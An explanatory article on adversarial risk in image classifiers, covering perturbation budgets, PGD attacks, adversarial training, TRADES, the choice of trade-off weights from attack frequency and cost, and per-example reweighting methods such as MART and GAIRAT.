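# Weighting adversarial risk when training machine learning models

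## What is adversarial risk, and how is a model trained against it?

Adversarial risk is a machine learning model's expected loss when someone alters each of its inputs in the worst way that a set limit allows. Loss measures how wrong an output is. Ordinary training lowers the standard risk, which is the expected loss on unaltered inputs, but a model with very low standard risk can still fail on altered ones. Training can also take adversarial risk into account, giving it more or less weight relative to standard risk, and more weight on some training examples than on others.

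An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after the addition of noise too faint for a person to see. Attackers have an obvious motive in computer security, where software that screens files often relies on a trained classifier. The author of a malicious PDF can rework the file until the classifier passes it as harmless. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists attacks of this kind on PDF screening, malware classifiers, Android app checks and network intrusion detectors.

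The taxonomy sorts attacks by when they happen. An evasion attack targets a trained model, whose parameters no longer change, so the attacker controls only the inputs. A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker manipulates training data to change what the model learns. Adversarial risk, as used here, concerns evasion. Vassilev and colleagues also classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and see the outputs. Black-box attacks are more realistic, but researchers mostly test against white-box attacks because they want to know how a model performs in the worst case.

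Research on adversarial examples in deep neural networks began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term. They altered a set of photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every one an ostrich, and they found that many altered inputs also fooled networks trained on different data. Their search method was slow, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy devised a one-step attack fast enough to run during training in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Training with this attack cut a digit classifier's error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues replaced the single step with many small ones in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) and wrote training as one optimisation problem.

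### The perturbation budget

To a model, an image is a long list of numbers x, one for each colour value of each pixel. The attacker adds a list of changes δ, so that the model receives x + δ. Without a limit on δ the attacker could swap the pig for a real airliner, and the model would be right to change its answer. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the attacker may make, and it needs a way of measuring size. Two are common:

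- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. A budget of ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε lets the attacker shift every number at once, each by up to ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). Here a large change to a few pixels uses up what the attacker could have spent on the rest.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so budgets often appear as fractions of 255. At ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, each value may move up or down by up to eight levels.

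*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses values of ε small enough that the correct label should stay the same throughout the permitted region. Croce and colleagues regard resistance to such changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, because a small rotation or a shift in colour can exceed ε by a wide margin and still look harmless to a person.

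### The two risks

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each class i, then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 using pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. This loss is near zero when p is near 1 and grows without bound as p falls to zero.

Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on an input x whose correct label is y, and E for the average over all the input–label pairs that the model may meet. The standard risk is

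R_std(θ) = E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

and the adversarial risk is

R_adv(θ) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker picks a separate δ for every input, with full knowledge of θ. Since δ = 0 is always within the budget, the adversarial risk is never lower than the standard risk, and at ε = 0 the two are equal. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) defines both risks for the simplest loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The standard risk is then the probability of a mistake, and the adversarial risk (which the paper calls "robust risk") is the probability that some permitted change leads to a mistake.

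Papers usually report the complements of these probabilities, measured on a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

### A linear example

The maximum in the adversarial risk is easy to work out for a linear model. For example, a model with two input features and weights (2, −1) computes the score 2x₁ − x₂. It predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative, so its decision boundary is the line where the score is zero. The input (0.5, 0.2), whose correct label is +1, has a score of 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the model classifies it correctly.

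An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε lowers the score most by moving each number against the sign of its weight. Lowering x₁ by ε reduces the score by 2ε, and raising x₂ by ε reduces it by another ε. The total reduction is 3ε, where 3 is the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. The table also shows the probability of the correct class, which for two classes is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), and the margin, which is that probability minus the model's highest probability for a wrong class.

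| ε | Worst input | Score | Probability of correct class | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.74 |

At ε = 0.1 the answer is still correct, but at ε = 0.3 the score is −0.1, so the margin is negative and the answer is wrong. The answer changes at ε = 0.8/3, or about 0.27. The effect of a given ε also depends on the norm. Under an ℓ2 budget the attacker can lower the score by at most ε × √(2² + 1²), about 2.24ε, so at ε = 0.3 the score would still be 0.13 and the answer correct.

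The more inputs a model has, the less an attacker needs to change each one, so with thousands of inputs a tiny change is enough. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear model has n weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can move the score by εmn, which grows with n. They tested a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on attacked ones, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

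They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because these networks too behave in a largely linear way. This part of the explanation has held up less well, since measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) show that deep networks are more non-linear along the attacked direction than along a random one. The way many small changes add up explains why linear models are vulnerable, but it is at best a partial explanation for deep networks.

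### Projected gradient descent

For a deep network nobody has a formula for the worst δ, so an attack has to search for it. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each number in the input, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. With an ℓ∞ budget, PGD runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
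2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and keep only the sign of each entry.
3. Move every number by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project back into the budget: reset any number that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value. For images, also keep each number within the valid range of pixel values.
5. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of rounds.

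In symbols, each round replaces x⁽ᵗ⁾ with Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ), where Π is the projection.

In the linear example, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1, suppose the random start is (0.6, 0.1). The loss always rises when x₁ falls and x₂ rises, so the attack moves through (0.5, 0.2), (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.5), the worst input in the table. A fifth step would lead to (0.1, 0.6), which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to (0.2, 0.5). The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues reaches the same point in a single step of size ε from x. One step is enough to find the worst input for a linear model, but in a deep network the gradient can change direction on the way, so many small steps find worse inputs than one large one.

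PGD can stop at a point that is the worst nearby but not the worst overall. To check how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that a model resistant to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone.

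### Training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training is training on adversarial examples generated against the model as it learns. Mądry and colleagues state its objective as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

that is, find the parameters with the lowest adversarial risk. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice the two alternate. The training program draws a batch of examples, runs PGD on each against the current parameters, and then makes an ordinary gradient update with the attacked inputs in place of the originals:

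θ ← θ − η ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y),

where δ* is the change that PGD found and η is the learning rate.

This update treats δ* as fixed, even though a different θ would have a different worst δ. The justification is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because modern networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. The adversarial loss nevertheless fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

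With η = 1, one ordinary update of the linear model on the unaltered input (0.5, 0.2) changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.16, −0.94). The score at the worst input for ε = 0.3 is then −0.04, which is still a mistake. An update on the attacked input (0.2, 0.5) instead gives weights of about (2.10, −0.74) and a worst-case score of +0.05, which is correct. The adversarial update moves the second weight much closer to zero, and the attacker had used that weight to turn a small positive score into an error.

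For photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. Their network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. Two other findings still influence how people train such models. Networks trained against the one-step attack with a large budget learned to handle the narrow range of examples that attack produces, but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks sometimes failed to learn and predicted the same class for every input. A small network may be unable to represent a robust decision boundary, which has to pass around a whole box of permitted changes at each training point, whereas an ordinary boundary only has to separate the points themselves.

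### Measuring robust accuracy

An attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists, so robust accuracy measured with any particular attack is an upper bound on the true figure. A weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. Certified methods give guaranteed lower bounds, but these are often far below the real robustness.

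PGD can itself be a weak attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) trace its failures partly to the fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of the model's decisions. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because the attack's gradients have become uninformative.

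Their remedy is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with settings that stay the same for every model:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that adjusts its own step size;
- the same method on a loss built from the gap between the correct logit and a wrong one, scaled so that multiplying the logits has no effect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake;
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients.

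An input counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks in AutoAttack. Croce and Hein ran them on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but one case, and lower by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. One model had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under the attack based on logit gaps. Adversarial training fared much better. The robust accuracy of the model released by Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test a new defence should pass, and a model that passes it can still fail against an attack designed for that model.

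Most published comparisons use three image collections. CIFAR-10, as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes it, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet has larger photographs, in 1,000 classes for the version in common use. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gathered the AutoAttack results of 186 robust models from the RobustBench ranking:

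| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ budget reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is over 30 points higher than that of the model by Mądry and colleagues, but it still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack.

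*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions whether these tests are a good guide to practice. It argues that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are so strong that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's do not carry over well to higher resolutions. These objections matter more for judging a deployed system than for comparing training methods, where a fixed and demanding test is still useful.

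## How much should attacks count against ordinary inputs?

The min-max objective trains a model only on attacked inputs, with no separate term for clean ones. The 7.9 points of clean accuracy that Mądry and colleagues lost may be too much to give up for a system that attackers rarely target. Most later methods therefore use a training loss with two terms, one for ordinary performance and one for resistance to attack, balanced by a single number called the trade-off weight.

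### The mixed loss

The simplest version adds the two losses:

L(θ, x, y) + λ · L(θ, x + δ*, y),

where δ* is the change that the attack found. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and as λ grows it approaches pure adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same idea in 2014 as a weighted average, with half the weight on each loss. They describe the even split as a first guess that worked well enough for them not to try others. On handwritten digits it cost nothing, and the error on clean digits even fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

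Photographs were harder. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on batches of 32 images, of which they attacked 16, and gave each attacked image a weight of λ = 0.3. The attacked images thus carried 4.8 / 20.8, or 23%, of the total weight. They also varied the number of attacked images per batch:

| Attacked images per batch of 32 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a one-step attack, ε = 16/255 |
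|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Attacking more than half the batch added almost no resistance and lowered clean accuracy by about another point. These figures greatly understate how much clean accuracy a network must give up to resist attacks, because the attack took only one step. Against a many-step attack with the same budget, a network trained this way got 1.5% of images right.

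*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) used PGD instead of the one-step attack, again weighted the two losses equally, and reported better results than training on attacked images alone. *Generalist++* (2025) represents all these choices with a single factor, where 0 is ordinary training, 1/2 is the even split and 1 is pure PGD training. The best value depends on the data. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), robustness on CIFAR-10 stopped improving once a similar factor passed 8/9, but on house-number photographs a larger value still helped and did little harm to clean accuracy.

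When a model misclassifies an unaltered input, the mistake raises both terms of the mixed loss, because the attacker can leave that input alone and still get an error.

### TRADES: separating the two kinds of error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, remove this double counting. With a loss that simply counts mistakes, they call the standard risk "natural error" and the adversarial risk "robust error", and they split the robust error into two parts:

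R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy.

The new term, the boundary error, is the probability that the model classifies an input correctly but some permitted change would move it across the decision boundary. The equation is exact because any input that fails under attack was either misclassified already or classified correctly until a permitted change moved it across the boundary. In the linear example of the previous section, the input (0.5, 0.2) adds to the boundary error at ε = 0.3, where the attack succeeds, but not at ε = 0.1.

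Neither error can be minimised directly, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. Training needs a surrogate, a smoother loss φ that stands in for the count. Take a two-class model whose score f(x) is positive for one class and negative for the other, with labels y of +1 and −1. The surrogate loss on a clean input is φ(f(x)y), and its average is R_φ. Zhang and colleagues require φ to be "classification-calibrated": wherever one label is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign must have a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. Common losses such as the logistic and hinge losses qualify. For these they prove that

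R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ) + E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(x) f(x + δ) / λ ) ].

Here R*_nat and R*_φ are the lowest values that any classifier could reach, and ψ is a function, fixed by the choice of φ, that relates excess surrogate loss to excess error. The proof is short:

1. By the decomposition, the left side equals the excess natural error plus the boundary error.
2. An older theorem on calibrated losses bounds the excess natural error by the ψ⁻¹ term.
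3. The boundary error is at most the probability that some permitted change flips the sign of f. When the sign flips, f(x) f(x + δ) is negative and φ is at least 1, so the average of φ is at least as large as that probability.

The third step works for every positive λ, because dividing by a positive number does not change a sign.

A second theorem shows that the bound is tight. For any level of excess robust error, there is some data distribution, classifier and λ for which the two sides of the bound are almost equal, so no better bound of this form could hold for all distributions. The bound may still be loose for a given network. The proof's example has only two input points and a classifier that gives both the same label, so there is no decision boundary to attack.

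Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on a small network that tells handwritten 1s from 3s. The two sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they call very small. But the network's robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounded.

### The loss used in practice

For many classes, the method replaces φ with losses on the model's output probabilities. As *SORA* (2026) writes it, TRADES minimises

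E[ cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ], with β = 1/λ,

where f(x) is now the list of class probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities q is from another set p: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ). It is zero when the two agree.

The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second rewards answers that don't change under attack, whether or not they are correct, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Because the second term doesn't use the label, it can also be computed on unlabelled images. The PGD attack now searches for the δ that moves the output furthest from the clean output. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of x because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at x.

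In the linear example, the worst change at ε = 0.3 produces a divergence of 0.094. The total loss is the clean cross-entropy of 0.37 plus β times this divergence, which comes to 0.47 at β = 1 and 0.94 at β = 6. At β = 6, the divergence term is larger than the cross-entropy, so training can reduce the loss more by making the model's output steadier under attack than by improving its predictions on clean inputs.

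Zhang and colleagues trained models at ten values of β and attacked them with PGD, using 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The budget was 0.031 (about 8/255) for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST.

| β = 1/λ | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 99.38% | 92.18% |
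| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 0.6 | 87.50% | 43.37% | 99.33% | 93.87% |
| 0.8 | 87.11% | 44.17% | 99.31% | 94.32% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 99.16% | 95.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

These figures come from a small network in 2019, and PGD alone can overstate robustness, but they clearly show diminishing returns from raising β. On CIFAR-10, the first increase, from 0.1 to 0.2, raised robust accuracy by 11.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8, while the last, from 4 to 5, raised robust accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2. On the easier digits, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range of β.

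On a larger CIFAR-10 network, raising β from 1 to 6 in TRADES lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised robust accuracy from 49.14% to 56.61%. The TRADES paper also reports a run of the mixed loss, which reached 85.25% clean and 45.89% robust accuracy, both lower than TRADES at β = 1.

### What the weight means

Suppose that attackers alter a share p of the inputs a model receives, always in the worst permitted way, and that every error costs the same. The model errs on untouched inputs at the rate R_nat and on attacked ones at the rate R_nat + R_bdy. Its expected error is

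(1 − p) R_nat + p (R_nat + R_bdy) = R_nat + p R_bdy.

The right weight for the boundary error is thus p, the share of inputs that attackers alter. If the mixed loss used true errors instead of surrogates, its λ would be p / (1 − p), so the even split would suit a model if attackers altered half of its inputs, and pure adversarial training would suit it if they altered all of them.

In a hypothetical example, model A has 5% natural error and 90% boundary error, while model B, trained to resist attack, has 13% and 35%.

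| Share of inputs attacked | Expected error, A | Expected error, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 14.8% |
| 14.5% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 32.0% | 23.5% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 48.0% |

B has 8 points more natural error and 55 points less boundary error, so it is the better choice once p exceeds 8/55 (about 14.5%). Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, derive the same rule in terms of accuracy. They advise against defending when the share of inputs an attacker can alter is at most Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob), where Δacc is the clean accuracy the defence loses and Δrob is the robust accuracy it gains. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the threshold is about 17%.

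A large enough p can favour a useless model. Zhang and colleagues describe a one-dimensional problem in which the correct label flips every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error but 100% boundary error, while one that gives every input the same label has 50% natural error and no boundary error. Their expected errors are p and 1/2, so the second classifier, which ignores the input, does better when attackers alter more than half the inputs.

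Some models are not the best choice at any p. In the invented example, a model C with 10% natural error and 70% boundary error would fall between A and B on both measures. C beats B only when p is below 8.6%, and A beats C throughout that range. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) points out a real case among three ImageNet models, where the middle one was not best at any p.

The formula treats p as fixed, but it may depend on which model is in use. Goodfellow notes that attackers may target a weaker model more often. In Samsinger and colleagues' game, an attacker stops when the expected reward no longer covers the costs. Suppose that attackers need a 60% success rate to make a profit. They succeed 95% of the time against A and 48% against B, so they give up if they see that B is in use. B's error is then 13% regardless of the share of inputs they could have altered, and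 it is lower than A's once that share exceeds 8.9%. Samsinger and colleagues expect such deterrence to be rare, because attacks are cheap and seldom punished. They think a rational attacker will usually alter every input within reach, which in practice may be as little as 1% of inputs.

A more basic objection is that an attacker may not need to perturb anything. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that raises natural error makes this easier, so B is more exposed. The formula therefore holds only for attackers who must start from a given input and stay within ε. In the same paper, Goodfellow, a co-author, defends the general approach, arguing that the trade-off should match the conditions of use and that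 assuming attackers are never present is usually as unrealistic as assuming they always are.

### When an attack costs more than an ordinary mistake

Errors under attack are often worse than ordinary ones. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) gives the example of a loan approved by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money, or a court may recover it, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. Gilmer and colleagues mention that in spam filtering, losing an important email is worse than letting spam through.

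Let an error on an attacked input cost r times as much as an error on an untouched one. In units of an ordinary error, the expected cost is

(1 − p) R_nat + p r (R_nat + R_bdy).

Dividing by 1 − p + pr, which does not depend on the model, leaves R_nat + w R_bdy, with

w = pr / (1 − p + pr).

When r = 1, w is p again. In general, w is the attacked inputs' share of everything at stake, so it lies between 0 and 1. If attackers alter 1% of inputs and all errors are equally harmful, w is 1% and model A is much better. At r = 20, w is 16.8% and model B is better. The two models are equally good when r is about 17.

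Raff and colleagues use a similar model and favour the defence by assuming that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model is as accurate under attack as on clean inputs. With equal costs, the robust model is worth having only if it gives up less than p times the ordinary model's accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, the limit is 0.95 percentage points. At r = 10, it rises to 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust training, partly because of its extra computing cost, but their advice clearly depends on r, since a tenfold error in r changes the permitted loss by about as much.

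Detecting attacks reduces the weight they should get. *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (Klemenc and Trittenbach, 2023) defines operational risk as the probability of damage times its size, and counts an attack as damaging only if it succeeds and nobody notices. If reviewers catch half of all attacked inputs before they do harm, the effective pr is halved. In the example with p = 1% and r = 20, w falls to 9.2%, and A is again better.

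### Why β is not an attack probability

The usual values of β in TRADES are too large for it to be this w. A weight on boundary error cannot exceed 1, however common attacks are and however much worse an error under attack is than an ordinary one. *SORA* sets β = 6 for CIFAR-10, following the recommendation of Zhang and colleagues.

β must be large to give attacks a noticeable influence because it multiplies a divergence, not an error rate. In the linear example, the boundary error for the single input is 0 at ε = 0.1 and 1 at ε = 0.3, while the divergence is 0.010 and 0.094. The divergence is a surrogate for the boundary error that adds a small penalty even when an attack leaves the answer unchanged, and a penalty much smaller than 1 when the answer changes. The cross-entropy on clean inputs is also a surrogate, with its own scale.

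The theory does not fix the value of λ. In the bound, λ is inside the loss, where it rescales the product of two scores, and any positive value is valid. Only the practical version moves it outside the loss as a multiplier. Zhang and colleagues say in a footnote that they rely on λ to approximate the effect of ψ⁻¹, the balance between the two errors and the closeness of the surrogate.

Their CIFAR-10 sweep shows that β and p can differ widely. If errors on attacked and ordinary inputs are equally harmful, β = 2 has the lowest expected error of the ten settings when attackers alter between about 34% and 49% of inputs. Raising β from 4 to 5 lowers expected error only when attackers alter more than 75% of inputs. These numbers would differ for another network, dataset or budget.

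Three recent papers treat β as a setting to tune, not as an estimate of how often attacks will occur. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fixes it at 1 to avoid giving TRADES an advantage over methods without such a setting. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) starts with a small β and raises it during training, and *MemLoss* (2025) varies β from 4 down to 1.5 to plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy.

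Surrogates raise a deeper problem than scale. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) states that, for the plain adversarial loss, minimising a convex surrogate such as the logistic or hinge loss leads to the lowest robust error for some data distributions, but no convex surrogate is guaranteed to do so for all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) goes further and argues that replacing errors with surrogates voids any guarantee about the trained model's robustness and produces weak attacks during training. It proposes giving attacker and defender separate objectives. So even a developer who knew p and r exactly could not count on getting the best model by putting w into the loss.

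A developer can train several models with different values of β, measure the clean and robust accuracy of each, and then use w to pick the one with the lowest R_nat + w R_bdy. The same procedure works for the mixed loss and for methods that give each training example its own weight. It requires measuring robust accuracy with a strong attack, because a weak one understates the boundary error. If B's true boundary error were 45% instead of 35%, the break-even share would rise from 14.5% to 17.8%.

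## How does training find the examples most at risk and weight them?

The trade-off weight applies equally to every training example, although some examples are much easier to attack than others. Several methods therefore multiply each example's loss by an example weight wᵢ and minimise

(1/n) Σ wᵢ · L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ*, yᵢ).

A weighting method needs a number that measures how vulnerable the model is on each example, and a rule that turns that number into a weight. Most methods also rescale the weights to average 1, because multiplying every loss by the same number would only change the size of the training steps.

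Adversarial training favours hard examples to some extent even before example weights are added. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. An attacked input with p = 0.25 therefore has a gradient 7.5 times as large as one with p = 0.9.

Three hypothetical examples from a two-class problem help compare the rules. Under attack, the "safe" example has p = 0.9 and a margin of 0.8, the "borderline" example has p = 0.55 and a margin of 0.1, and the "fooled" example has p = 0.25 and a margin of −0.5.

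### MART: low confidence on the clean input

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, started from an experiment on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained a small network until it classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They took the 13% that it got wrong and an equally large set that it got right, and retrained the network several times, changing the treatment of one set at a time:

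- Leaving the misclassified images unattacked during training sharply lowered the final robust accuracy. Doing the same with the correctly classified set had little effect.
- Swapping PGD for a one-step attack made almost no difference on the misclassified images, but lowered robust accuracy somewhat on the others.
- Adding a divergence term like the one in TRADES raised robust accuracy, and did so more when they added it for the misclassified images.

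They concluded that for misclassified images the choice of loss matters more than the strength of the attack. Their method, MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), minimises

BCE(x′, y) + λ · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) · (1 − p_y(x)),

where x′ is the attacked input, f gives the list of class probabilities, and p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class on the clean input.

The first term is a "boosted" cross-entropy, BCE = −log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′)). The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy on the attacked input. The second grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class, so reducing it widens the margin between that class and the correct one. The KL term is the divergence used in TRADES.

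The last factor, 1 − p_y(x), is the example weight. The theoretical version of the loss counts mistakes, and its divergence term applies only to examples that the model misclassifies without any attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues replace that condition with a smooth surrogate, 1 − p_y(x). If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on the clean input, the weight is 0.05. If the probability is 0.2, the weight is 0.8, which is 16 times as large.

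This weight affects only the divergence term, and its influence can be small. In the linear example from the first section, with ε = 0.3, the boosted cross-entropy is 1.49, the divergence is 0.094 and the weight is 0.31. With λ = 5, as in the main experiments, the weighted term adds 0.15 to the cross-entropy of 1.49.

On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network, MART reached 83.07% accuracy on clean images and 55.57% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 82.90% and 50.25% for TRADES. Removing the example weights and replacing the boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy each lowered robust accuracy, so the weights explain only part of the gain. Most of MART's lead over TRADES disappeared in later tests with AutoAttack.

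### GAIRAT: counting the steps of an attack

MART never looks at how an attack unfolds. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, use the attack itself as the signal. Their method, GAIRAT, runs K steps of PGD from the clean input and counts the steps, κ, needed to change a correct answer into a wrong one. An input that the model already misclassifies has κ = 0, and one that PGD never manages to turn has κ = K. The weight is

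w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and λ is a constant that shifts the curve (it has nothing to do with the λ in MART or TRADES). With a very large λ every weight is 1, which is ordinary adversarial training. With K = 10 and λ = 0, the weights are:

| κ | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.99995 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |

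GAIRAT then divides each weight by the total for the batch. In a batch of three examples with κ = 0, 5 and 8, the examples get 66.6%, 33.3% and 0.2% of the weight, so the last one has almost no effect on training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues present the formula as a heuristic and leave open which rule is best. They also begin with a "burn-in" period in which all weights are 1, because distance to the decision boundary means little until the model has learned a reasonable one.

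The argument for unequal weights is that networks have limited capacity, and a robust network needs more of it because it has to give the right answer throughout a box around each image. After 100 epochs (passes through the training data), even networks with ample capacity for ordinary training still made errors on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, and adding many more parameters reduced the errors only modestly. At ε = 16/255, an 18-layer network could not fit all the clean training images. If capacity is this scarce, the argument goes, training should use it on examples near the decision boundary, where a small shift of the boundary changes the outcome, rather than on examples that are already safe.

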